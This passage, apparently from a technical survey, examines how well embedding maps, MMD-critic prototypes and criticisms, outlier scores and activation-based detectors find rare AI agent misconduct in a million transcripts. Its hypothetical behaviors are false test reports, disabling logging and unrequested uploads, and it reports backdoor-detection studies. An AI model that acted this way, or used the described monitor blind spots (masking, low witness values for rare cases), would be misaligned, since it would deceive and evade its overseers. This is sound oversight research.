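Many tools then reduce the embeddings to two dimensions to draw a map that people can look at. A common method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each item near its closest neighbors. It measures closeness relative to each item's surroundings, so even a very isolated item is drawn toward its neighbors on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that such a map cannot show how extreme an outlier is, and that sharply separated clusters on a map can come from data with almost no separation.

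In a demonstration on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, every fraudulent record was an outlier in the original data, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, left most of the fraudulent records separate.

Zhong and colleagues tried principal component analysis and three other methods for Hodoscope, and chose t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. They calculate densities on the t-SNE map and acknowledge that misconduct in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. The 40 cases of B might appear as a small patch, but the single case of C would probably end up beside ordinary uploads. Anyone looking for isolated cases should therefore calculate outlier scores from the original embeddings and use the map only for browsing.

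## Selecting typical examples and the examples they fail to represent

Once transcripts have embeddings, MMD-critic can select prototypes and then criticisms, the transcripts that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced the method in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* to help people understand large collections of data, arguing that prototypes alone are rarely enough. Someone searching transcripts for misconduct would hope to find it among the criticisms.

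### Choosing the prototypes

The method compares a corpus of n transcripts with m prototypes taken from it. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different the two collections are. The squared MMD is the average kernel score within the corpus, minus twice the average score between the corpus and the prototypes, plus the average score within the prototypes. If the prototypes are distributed exactly like the corpus, all three averages are equal and the squared MMD is zero.

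The first average does not depend on which prototypes the program picks. Dropping it and reversing the sign of the rest gives the score that MMD-critic tries to make as high as possible:

J = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where the x's are transcripts in the corpus and the z's are prototypes. The first term is relevance, which is high when the prototypes are close to many transcripts. The second is redundancy, which is high when the prototypes are close to one another.

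There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program chooses prototypes greedily. It starts with none and at each step adds the transcript that gives the highest J.

Suppose a corpus of ten transcripts has six test runs, three spreadsheet edits and one upload, and the kernel is 1 for two transcripts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If a test run is the only prototype, the relevance is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the redundancy is 1, so J is 0.2. J would be −0.4 for a spreadsheet edit and −0.8 for the upload, so a test run is selected first. The table shows the next steps.

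| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test run | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 test runs | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 test run, 1 spreadsheet edit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 test runs, 1 spreadsheet edit | 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 2 test runs, 1 spreadsheet edit, 1 upload | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.425 |

The second prototype is a spreadsheet edit, because another test run would add nothing at that point. The third is a second test run, which brings the prototypes close to the corpus's 6:3:1 proportions.

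### When greedy selection is close to the best

Greedy selection provably reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible score if the score is zero for an empty set, never falls as the set grows, and has diminishing returns (submodularity). Diminishing returns means that adding a transcript to a set never raises the score by more than adding it to a subset of that set.

The tiny corpus violates the second condition because adding the fourth prototype lowers J from 0.444 to 0.425. Greedy selection still finds the best set of three here, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

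Kim and colleagues proved that the conditions hold if different items have very low kernel scores with one another. Szabó (2017), in slides that work through the proof, gives the limit as an item's score with itself divided by n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3, where n is the number of items. For a million transcripts, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁸ of that score. To meet it with a Gaussian kernel, every pair of transcripts would have to be more than nine kernel widths apart, and the kernel would be useless for identifying similar transcripts. Jitkrittum (2017), also in slides on the paper, raised the same problem by asking what happens if n is very large.

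The documentation for Xplique's *MMDCritic*, which implements the method, states that the Gaussian kernel meets the requirement. This is true only if the kernel is narrow enough and no two items are identical. The proof's conditions are sufficient, so greedy selection may work well without them, but users have no guarantee at this scale.

### Choosing the criticisms

To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic uses the *witness function*:

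f(x) = (average kernel score between x and the corpus) − (average kernel score between x and the prototypes).

This is the density of the corpus at x minus the density of the prototypes there. It is positive where a region has too few prototypes for its size and negative where it has too many. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had already used the function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data. MMD-critic uses it with the prototypes in place of the model.

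With the three prototypes chosen above, the witness value is 0.1 for the upload (0.1 − 0), −0.067 for the test runs (0.6 − 0.667) and −0.033 for the spreadsheet edits (0.3 − 0.333). MMD-critic uses the absolute value, which is largest for the upload, so the upload becomes the first criticism, as a reviewer would want.

With only two prototypes, the first criticism is instead an ordinary spreadsheet edit. Spreadsheet edits make up 30% of the corpus but half of the prototypes, so their witness value is −0.2, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.1 for both the upload and the test runs. The number of prototypes the analyst chooses can therefore determine whether the odd transcript comes first. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms as the points with the largest witness values, taking the sign into account. That would exclude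 the spreadsheet edits, though the upload would still tie with the test runs.

Ranking by the witness function alone could fill the list with near-copies of one transcript. MMD-critic therefore chooses the set of criticisms C that maximizes

Σ |f(x)| + log det K,

where the sum runs over C and K is the table of kernel scores between its members. For two criticisms with a kernel score of s, the second term is ln(1 − s²). It is zero if they have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical.

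### The three behaviors in the example corpus

There seems to be no published test of MMD-critic on rare misconduct, so the figures here come from applying its formula to the invented corpus. Suppose there are 100 prototypes and the kernel is again 1 for two transcripts in the same group and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the embeddings put all the cases of each misaligned behavior in a separate group, which favors the method. The witness value for a group is then its share of the corpus minus its share of the prototypes.

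| Group | Share of corpus | Prototypes | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braille knitting patterns | 3% | 1 | 0.02 |
| A routine task | 0.4% | 0 | 0.004 |
| A: false test reports | 0.2% | 0 | 0.002 |
| B: logging switched off | 0.004% | 0 | 0.00004 at most |
| C: unrequested upload | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.000001 |

The harmless Braille sessions score ten times as high as A, 500 times as high as B and 20,000 times as high as C. Exact greedy selection would give them three prototypes and bring their value to zero, but an analyst who took one prototype from each cluster could easily give them only one. Even a perfect allocation leaves rounding errors, because few groups' shares are whole percentages. Those errors can reach about 0.005, more than twice A's value and over 100 times B's. Criticism therefore favors large groups that the prototypes represent badly over rare groups.

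The value for B is an upper bound, because real embeddings may scatter its cases. A case of B that lies among thousands of Django repairs has roughly the same witness value as those repairs. Cases of A occur in many different tasks, so each one also has roughly the same witness value as the transcripts around it.

C's value comes entirely from its similarity to itself, which contributes 1/n. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) explains the underlying problem for particle physics, where the witness function compares collider data with the expected background. The witness value of an unexpected group grows in proportion to the group's share of the data. If the data otherwise match the background, a single extreme event has an expected witness value of zero once its comparison with itself is left out. Dorigo concludes that the function measures "a coherent distributional departure,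 not isolated improbability", so a large group of events that each look ordinary can score higher than one very strange event.

The prototypes themselves are more useful for finding A. With this kernel, greedy selection gives each group prototypes in proportion to its size, much like a random sample without the chance variation. A would get its first prototype after roughly 250 selections, whereas random reading would take an average of 500 transcripts to find it. For B, the figures are about 12,500 and 24,400. The prototypes therefore only halve the reading, even with embeddings that separate the behaviors perfectly.

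### How the diversity term changes the selection

With the simple kernel, the log-determinant term only prevents the program from choosing two criticisms from the same group. If the kernel is smooth, such as the Gaussian, the term can outweigh the witness function. Witness values in the example corpus are a few hundredths at most, while a kernel score of only 0.2 with an earlier criticism lowers a candidate's score by 0.04.

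Suppose the first criticism is a Braille session. Three candidates for the second might score as follows.

| Candidate | Witness value | Kernel score with first criticism | Diversity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Braille session | 0.02 | 0.9 | −1.66 | −1.64 |
| A badly represented invoicing task | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| C: unrequested upload | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |

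C now scores highest, although it had the lowest witness value. MMD-critic is still a poor way to find C, because any other isolated transcript, such as a corrupted log or a one-off question about sundials, would score about as well, and a million transcripts may include thousands of them. MMD-critic is now selecting mostly for spread, and when Zhong and colleagues selected actions only for spread, the resulting order was worse than random on two of their three testbeds.

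An analyst could restore the witness function's influence by multiplying the diversity term by a small number, but that would bring back the preference for large groups. Jitkrittum listed the effect of removing the term among the paper's open questions.

### Evidence from digits and a pilot study

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes on scanned handwritten digits, using a simple classifier that gave each new digit the label of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than the rate with prototypes from two older methods, and the advantage was greatest when there were few prototypes. This is reasonable evidence that MMD-critic summarizes data well, but the test did not use the criticisms.

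They also ran the method on photographs of dogs. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, which they described as unusual but potentially frequent. The equivalent in a transcript corpus might be a transcript with an odd format or subject in which the agent did nothing wrong.

The main evidence for criticisms is a pilot study with four participants. In each question, participants assigned a new image to one of six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes. The examples shown to illustrate the groups varied. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

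| Examples shown | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |

Criticisms came with a gain of 12.5 percentage points over prototypes alone, but answers took about a third longer. With four people and such large spreads, the gain could easily be chance. Jitkrittum, whose slides reproduce these results, also pointed out how few people took part. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one. Nine years later, *SAMOSA* (2025), which selects unusual items for people to label, cites the pilot as a reason to think that such items might help the labelers, but leaves testing this to future work.

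Even a large version of the study would not show whether criticisms help people find misconduct, because the participants had to learn what each group looks like, while a transcript reviewer has to find a few bad cases among a million.

In the reviews of the paper that NIPS (2016) published, one reviewer wrote that choosing criticisms seems to be a form of outlier selection, yet the paper compares the method only with ways of choosing prototypes. The reviewer called these baselines "straw-men". Another reviewer noted that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the study did not test.

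The first objection is correct about the missing comparison, but the two kinds of method can disagree sharply, as they do in the example corpus. Transcript C is as isolated as a transcript can be, yet it has the lowest witness value in the table. Only an experiment can show which ranking finds more misconduct. In their slides on the paper, Kim and colleagues listed human experiments comparing their method with outlier methods as future work.

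No later study appears to have made the comparison. *MARGIN* (2017) proposes another way to choose criticisms and compares it with MMD-critic by training a classifier on the criticisms alone. MARGIN's criticisms led to much higher error, which the paper interprets as a sign that they are less typical. *MMDCP* (2025) uses MMD to detect outliers and compares the result with standard outlier detectors, but does not select criticisms.

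### Larger corpora and weighted prototypes

The program does not have to store the full table of kernel scores, which for a million transcripts has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 terabytes. It needs each transcript's average score with the corpus, which it can calculate in batches, and each transcript's scores with the prototypes chosen so far, which fill about 400 megabytes for 100 prototypes. With embeddings of 3,072 numbers, calculating the averages requires about 6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which would probably take a modern AI chip minutes. Comparing the corpus's 50 million individual actions with one another would take 2,500 times as long.

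Sampling takes less memory but works badly for rare behavior. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts needs a table of only 400 megabytes, but it has a 33% chance of including at least one case of B and a 1% chance of including C. An analyst could still use the sample to estimate the corpus's density and calculate witness values for every transcript, but with the simple kernel, every case of B would get a value of zero in two samples out of three.

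Another remedy is to represent each transcript as a list of numbers, so that the kernel score for two transcripts is the dot product of their lists. A transcript's average score with the corpus is then a single dot product with the corpus's average list. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) gives the storage requirement of this approach for kernel herding, a close relative of MMD-critic's prototype selection. Storage grows with the number of items times the length of the lists, and would be about 12 gigabytes for the example corpus. For a Gaussian kernel, short lists only approximate the scores, and the error could easily exceed B's witness value of 0.00004.

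ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) addresses a different weakness by giving each prototype a weight. A single Braille prototype with a weight of 0.03 could represent all 30,000 sessions, which would bring their witness value to zero. The method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian. Its performance guarantee is weaker than MMD-critic's 63%, but it does not require nearly all kernel scores to vanish.

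With the simple kernel, ProtoDash would choose one prototype from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on. At most 500 groups can each make up 0.2% or more of a corpus, so A would certainly appear within a review budget of 500. B might not appear, because up to 25,000 groups could be at least as large as B.

ProtoDash can also select items from one collection to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by making one digit increasingly common in the target collection. When the target contained only that digit, ProtoDash selected almost only images of it, while MMD-critic's selections did not adapt to the target.

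They also used ProtoDash to find regular customers of a large retailer who resembled members of its loyalty group. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of the 100 customers with the highest weights joined the group the following year. About 1 in 8,000 regular customers was known to have done so a year earlier. The precision is high, but the selected customers were also frequent visitors and heavy spenders, and the test did not compare ProtoDash with a simple ranking by spending.

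A reviewer could use the method in the same way to find transcripts that resemble known cases of B. This requires some cases to start with, so it suits behavior that reviewers have already identified.

ProtoDash is less useful for finding unknown behavior. Its criticisms are the items with the lowest weights or those farthest from the prototypes. Gurumoorthy and colleagues judged them only by looking at badly written digits. The abstract of a later version, *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, equates criticisms with outliers, but the 2017 experiments included no outlier detector.

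### Uses on language-model outputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used MMD-critic to choose language-model transcripts for people to read. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic's prototype selection to find image regions that illustrate what an image classifier has learned.

Researchers have also applied MMD itself to language models. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) detects hallucinations by comparing sets of a model's generations for the same prompt. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the responses of 32 models. The distances between models ranked nearly the same whether it compared individual tokens or whole sentences (a rank correlation of 0.98), so MMD can pick up consistent differences in what models write. But differences between whole models are far larger than the difference that 40 cases of B make to a corpus of a million.

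*Sample What You Say* (2026) turns the witness function into a training reward so that a model produces answers in the proportions it states. For separate answers, the witness value is the model's excess probability of giving each answer, the same simplification as in the example corpus. *ICLHerd* (2026) uses herding to choose training data and warns that too narrow a kernel makes the selected items cluster around the examples they are meant to match.

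*Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) tested MMD-critic on picking documents that show how groups differ. MMD-critic did significantly worse than methods designed for the task. It chooses prototypes for each group without considering the other groups.

*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) studies which outputs people should grade to rank text generators, a problem closer to transcript review. It finds that coresets, small subsets meant to give the same result as the full data, fall short because nobody knows the human grades when choosing the subset. A search for misconduct has the same difficulty. The program can make the selected embeddings closely match the corpus, but it has no information about which transcripts a reviewer would judge misaligned.

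## Scoring transcripts by how isolated they are

Outlier scores rank transcripts by how isolated they are, so transcript C, which had the lowest witness value in the example corpus, could come first. Four scores are common, and each is based on a different assumption about ordinary data.

### Four outlier scores

The simplest score is the distance from an item to its k-th nearest neighbor, where the analyst chooses k. It is reliable only if ordinary items are all about equally close to their neighbors. But test runs may resemble one another far more closely than research reports do, in which case ordinary reports get high scores.

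Local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing an item's density with the density around its neighbors. Let d(p, o) be the distance between items p and o, and let dₖ(o) be the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbor. The reachability distance from p to o is

reach(p, o) = max(dₖ(o), d(p, o)),

which stops very close pairs from producing extreme densities. The local density of p is

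lrd(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbors of p),

and the score is

LOF(p) = (average of lrd(o) over the k nearest neighbors of p) / lrd(p).

A score near 1 means p is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a higher score means it is less crowded. LOF assumes that density changes gradually, so ordinary items have roughly the same density as the items around them.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, so that nine transcripts lie on a line. Four test runs are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, an unrequested upload is at 8, and four research reports are at 50, 60, 70 and 80. With k = 2, the upload's neighbors are the test runs at 3 and 2, at reachability distances of 5 and 6, so its density is 1/5.5, or 0.18. Each of those test runs has an average reachability distance of 1.5 and a density of 0.67, so the upload's LOF is about 3.7. Every other transcript has an LOF of exactly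 1.

An isolation forest scores an item by how few random cuts separate it from other items, without measuring distances. It draws a small random sample of items, often 256, picks one of the numbers in the embedding at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value. It keeps cutting the parts the same way until each item is alone. An item in an empty region needs few cuts. If an item needs h cuts on average over many samples, its score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the average expected for a sample of that size (about 10.2 for 256). An item that needs 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5. The method assumes that cuts on single numbers rarely separate ordinary items quickly.

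HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that can leave items out as noise. It redefines the distance between two items as the largest of their actual distance and each item's distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. It links all pairs closer than a threshold, then gradually lowers the threshold so that the groups break up. A fragment smaller than a chosen minimum size drops out instead of becoming a new cluster. The algorithm keeps the clusters that persist best as the threshold falls and labels the remaining items as noise.

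HDBSCAN's outlier score is 1 − e′/e, where e is the threshold at which the item drops out and e′ is the threshold at which the densest part of its cluster breaks up. The score relies on ordinary data forming dense groups of at least the minimum size, with emptier space between them. With a minimum size of 3, the reports in the example separate from the other transcripts at a threshold of 42. The upload drops out at 6 and the test runs at 2, so the upload scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The upload dropped out after its cluster had formed, so HDBSCAN still doesn't label it as noise, and someone who reads only the noise points would miss it.

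| Transcripts | Distance to 2nd neighbor | LOF | Average cuts in an isolation forest | HDBSCAN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs (0, 1, 2, 3) | 1–2 | 1 | 3.7–4.7 | 0 |
| Upload (8) | 6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| Reports (50, 60, 70, 80) | 10–20 | 1 | 2.5–3.4 | 0 |

Only LOF and HDBSCAN rank the upload first. All four reports outrank it by neighbor distance. The isolation forest needs fewer cuts to isolate the report at 80 than the upload, because that report is at the edge of the data.

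### Repeated misconduct hides itself

If the agent makes two more unrequested uploads, at 8.1 and 8.2, each upload has two close neighbors. With k = 2, the uploads' neighbor distances fall to 0.2 or less, the lowest in the data, and their LOF scores fall to between 0.9 and 1.3. This effect is called masking. Outliers that resemble one another form a dense cluster, so they no longer look isolated.

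The choice of k determines how large a group of similar transcripts must be to go undetected. Suppose each of the 40 cases of behavior B, disabling logging, has the other 39 within 0.1 of it in the embedding space, and the nearest other transcripts are 0.5 away.

| k | Distance to k-th neighbor, case of B | Distance to k-th neighbor, nearby ordinary transcript | LOF, case of B |
|---|---|---|---|
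| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

At k = 10, a case of B looks more typical than an ordinary transcript. Once k reaches 40, its distance to the k-th neighbor marks it as isolated, because that neighbor must come from outside the group. LOF needs a k well above the size of the group, because it averages over all the neighbors, and at k = 40 all but one of them are other cases of B.

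Raising k to 100 also makes harmless groups of up to 100 transcripts look isolated, such as one customer's 60 sessions translating hymns into Faroese. Behavior A would require a k of at least 2,000 even if its 2,000 cases all lay together, which they do not. Setting HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size involves the same tradeoff. The cases of B can form their own cluster if the minimum is 10 but not if it is 100.

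Isolation forests are less prone to masking because they use small samples. Only about 1% of 256-transcript samples from the corpus would contain any case of B, so the cases rarely mask one another.

Two benchmarks provide unusually direct evidence of masking because both drew 3,432 legitimate and 146 spam emails from the same source and used the same OpenAI embedding model. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) left the spam in the data from which the detectors learned what was normal, while *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) let them learn from legitimate emails only. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The ECOD detector checks whether each number in an embedding is extreme for the corpus, without comparing neighbors.

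| Detector | Spam left in the reference data | Legitimate emails only |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| ECOD | 0.95 | 0.93 |

LOF did worse than chance when the reference data included spam, while ECOD was barely affected. Masking is the most likely explanation, although the comparison is not exact because Li and colleagues also cleaned the text and tested on fewer legitimate emails. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in spam text messages, where the nearest-neighbor score was below chance with every embedding they tried, between 0.17 and 0.45. They note that spam forms compact clusters.

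Someone searching deployment logs is in the position of the first column, because nobody has removed the misconduct in advance.

### What fills the top of the list

Isolated transcripts are mostly harmless. Suppose 10,000 transcripts in the example corpus, or 1%, are more isolated than C because they are in rare languages, contain corrupted logs or come from people with unusual habits. Then C ranks below 10,000th even if the embedding places it far from ordinary uploads, and reviewers who read only the top 500 will miss it. If those transcripts are instead exactly as isolated as C and ties are ordered randomly, the reviewers have about a 5% chance of reading C.

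The benchmark *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) uses emails from two busy accounts at the energy company Enron as normal data, and emails from accounts with only one message as anomalies. With the best embedding, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, separated the two groups almost perfectly (0.99). That counts as success on the benchmark, but a reviewer looking for misconduct would get a list of infrequent users.

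An analyst can reduce the problem by scoring transcripts within each language or type of task, so that a Faroese transcript is compared only with other Faroese ones. However, the analyst has to choose the groups, and small groups have few neighbors to compare against.

Another difficulty is that distances tend to become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. If the coordinates of two random points are independent and follow the same bell curve, the distance between the points typically varies by about 52% of its average in two dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it varies by only about 1.3%, so the nearest and farthest items are almost equally far away.

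Real embeddings are less extreme because their dimensions are correlated. When Li and colleagues compressed OpenAI's embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 768, LOF's score on news articles fell from 0.90 to 0.80. The extra dimensions evidently held more useful information than noise.

No isolation score helps when the transcript containing the misconduct is not isolated. Embeddings mostly reflect a transcript's subject, so a routine repair that ends with a false test report lies in one of the densest parts of the corpus.

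### Benchmarks on text

*NLP-ADBench* tests 19 detection methods on eight datasets. Sixteen of the methods combine one of eight detectors with embeddings from either OpenAI or BERT, a language model from 2018. The benchmark builds its datasets from existing collections of labeled texts, treating one category in each as the anomaly and keeping only some of its texts. The table shows five of the datasets and the average over all eight.

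| Anomaly | LOF, BERT | LOF, OpenAI | Isolation forest, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment among other BBC news | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| World news among other news | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Spam among emails | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fear among other emotions | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Negative among positive movie reviews | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

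The isolation forest performed close to chance, and the better embedding did not help. This is probably because each cut uses only one of 3,072 numbers, while the difference between two subjects is spread over many of them.

*Text-ADBench* is larger, with 12 datasets, 33 embeddings and 10 embedding-based detectors. Xiao and Fan conclude that embedding quality largely determines the result and that neural-network detectors have no advantage over simpler ones. The nearest-neighbor score had the highest average, 0.91, when paired with the best embedding for each dataset. Its average over all embeddings was 0.78.

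Whether the embedding or the detector matters more depends on the options compared. In *Text-ADBench*, choosing the best embedding for the nearest-neighbor score adds 0.13, and using that score instead of an isolation forest adds about 0.10. In *NLP-ADBench*, switching from BERT to OpenAI embeddings adds 0.13 to LOF, while switching from an isolation forest to LOF adds 0.27. The best embedding also differs between datasets, and Xiao and Fan could identify it only because they had labels. Someone searching for unknown misconduct has none, so the average of 0.78 is the more realistic figure.

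Even that figure is optimistic for transcripts. In both benchmarks, detectors learn from normal texts only, and anomalies make up 12% to 63% of the test items in *Text-ADBench*. LOF's best score in the table is also only 0.96, and in an earlier example a score of 0.99 left no case of B among the first 500 transcripts.

Most of the anomalies are texts about a different subject or from a different kind of sender. The anomalies most like misconduct in an ordinary task have the usual subject but a different attitude or purpose, and detectors score much lower on these. Examples include negative movie reviews, hate speech and offensive posts. Few combinations of embedding and detector in *TAD-Bench* scored above 0.6 on hate speech and offensive posts, and Cao and colleagues found that these posts lie scattered among normal ones.

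Newer detectors have not solved this. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) leaves to future work the detection of text that resembles normal text but contains misleading information or factual errors. Behavior A fits that description fairly well.

Xiao and Fan also gave two small language models 100 normal texts and asked them to score other texts for abnormality. The models averaged 0.55 and 0.56, against 0.77 to 0.81 for embedding-based detectors on the same data. But on the two movie-review datasets the better model scored 0.73 and 0.82, while no embedding-based detector exceeded 0.56. Both models are several generations old, so the low averages are weak evidence about current ones. The result on reviews still suggests that a model reading the text can detect differences that don't show up in distances between embeddings.

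### Agent transcripts

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested outlier detection on the steps of AI agents. GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps, such as closing a music app in the middle of a request for song charts, into copies of 836 good runs. Advani averaged the embeddings of each run's steps and gave the averages to three standard detectors. The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high.

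| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Language-model judges (four models) | 0.77–0.93 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 |

About 46% of the runs in this test had inserted errors, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 0.46. The isolation forest and the support vector machine did no better. Advani attributes this to the averaging, which hides one odd step among many normal ones.

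Trajectory Guard, a small neural network trained on 5,752 good runs, reads the steps in order and checks whether they suit the task and whether it can reconstruct the sequence. It takes 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than the judges. But its precision implies that it flagged about 5% of the good runs, and at that rate it would raise roughly 50,000 false flags in the example corpus. Its F1 also fell from 0.96 on runs of 2–5 steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, and real agent runs can be much longer. Much misconduct also doesn't involve out-of-place steps like the inserted ones. In behavior A, for example, the problem is a missing step.

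Many other detectors for agent runs do not search for isolated items. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to find faulty steps, using correct runs that have been deliberately altered. General-purpose models performed poorly on the same task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several other systems, most of which need labeled examples, templates of normal runs or a language model. One of these systems, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless records.

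None of these tests measures how early a reader would find real misconduct in a list sorted by isolation. The section on comparing groups describes a test that comes closer, in which Zhong and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with density differences on agents that cheated.

### Outliers in a model's internal activations

Outlier detection can also work directly on a model's activations, the internal numbers that a sparse autoencoder turns into features. Unlike the embedding of a single sentence, activations depend on everything earlier in the transcript, so they could differ between a true and a false report that tests passed. Recomputing them for a stored transcript requires running it through the model again with access to the weights, which customers who reach a closed model only through an API don't have.

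In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names. The detectors learned from activations on easy questions with correct answers, then scored harder questions with new names.

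LOF averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, it scored about the same (0.84) when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, so it did not depend on a visible error. It may still have responded partly to the names. An earlier version with only two names was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors could recognize the name itself.

Results varied greatly by task but little by detector. The average across detectors on Llama was about 0.9 or higher for arithmetic but close to chance for questions about city populations (0.49) and sentiment (0.53), although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. LOF's scores correlated at 0.97 with those from Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item is from the average after scaling each direction by how much it normally varies. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may suit low-stakes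 uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance on the change in activations from one layer to the next. It subtracts the average change on clean data from each layer's change, divides each number by its usual spread, and takes the length of the result. This gives heavy weight to small shifts in numbers that normally barely move. Like LOF in the previous experiment, the method needs trusted reference data.

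*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that works from a model's weights, so it needs no labeled or trusted examples. The method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and extracts the 40 directions per layer in which the two differ most. As traffic arrives, it records the highest and lowest similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a transcript if any token's similarity falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it.

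The chance of wrongly flagging the n-th ordinary transcript is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions, because a new transcript is unlikely to set a record after many others. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound is 0.26% after a million transcripts.

They tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic and had already widened the range. On three models trained to forget a subject, it flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of responses about that subject.

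By comparison, principal component analysis of the activations separated out the prompts with a trigger when there were 313 of them but not when there were ten, so it is poorly suited to finding conduct as rare as B.

The range itself can cause masking. After the first case of B widens the range, the method may not flag similar cases, so it could reveal B and still miss most of the affected accounts.

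Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million chat transcripts, as many as in the example corpus, through three open models without looking for anything in particular. GPT-5.1 summarized the ten transcripts with the highest similarity to each direction and the ten with the lowest. The summaries showed that Qwen 2.5 often used emojis. They confirmed this with 50 new prompts, on which Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

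This shows the method can find unknown habits, though this one was harmless and common. The summaries tend to keep only what all ten transcripts share, so they would probably omit a single case like C. The method also finds only behavior that occurs in the traffic, and it needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the suspect model with a clean public model, so they don't need the suspect model's original base. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then score new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The clean model doesn't learn a hidden behavior from ordinary prompts, so the difference should be large on prompts near the behavior's trigger.

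They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the top ten with a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. For four backdoors they had trained, the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for random order. One of these models quoted Voldemort when users gushed about Harry Potter, and related prompts ranked high even without the exact trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to find, but the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. Because the method ranks prompts, it suggests where a model might misbehave, and a reviewer still has to read the transcripts to learn whether it did.

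## Grouping similar transcripts and reporting only the groups

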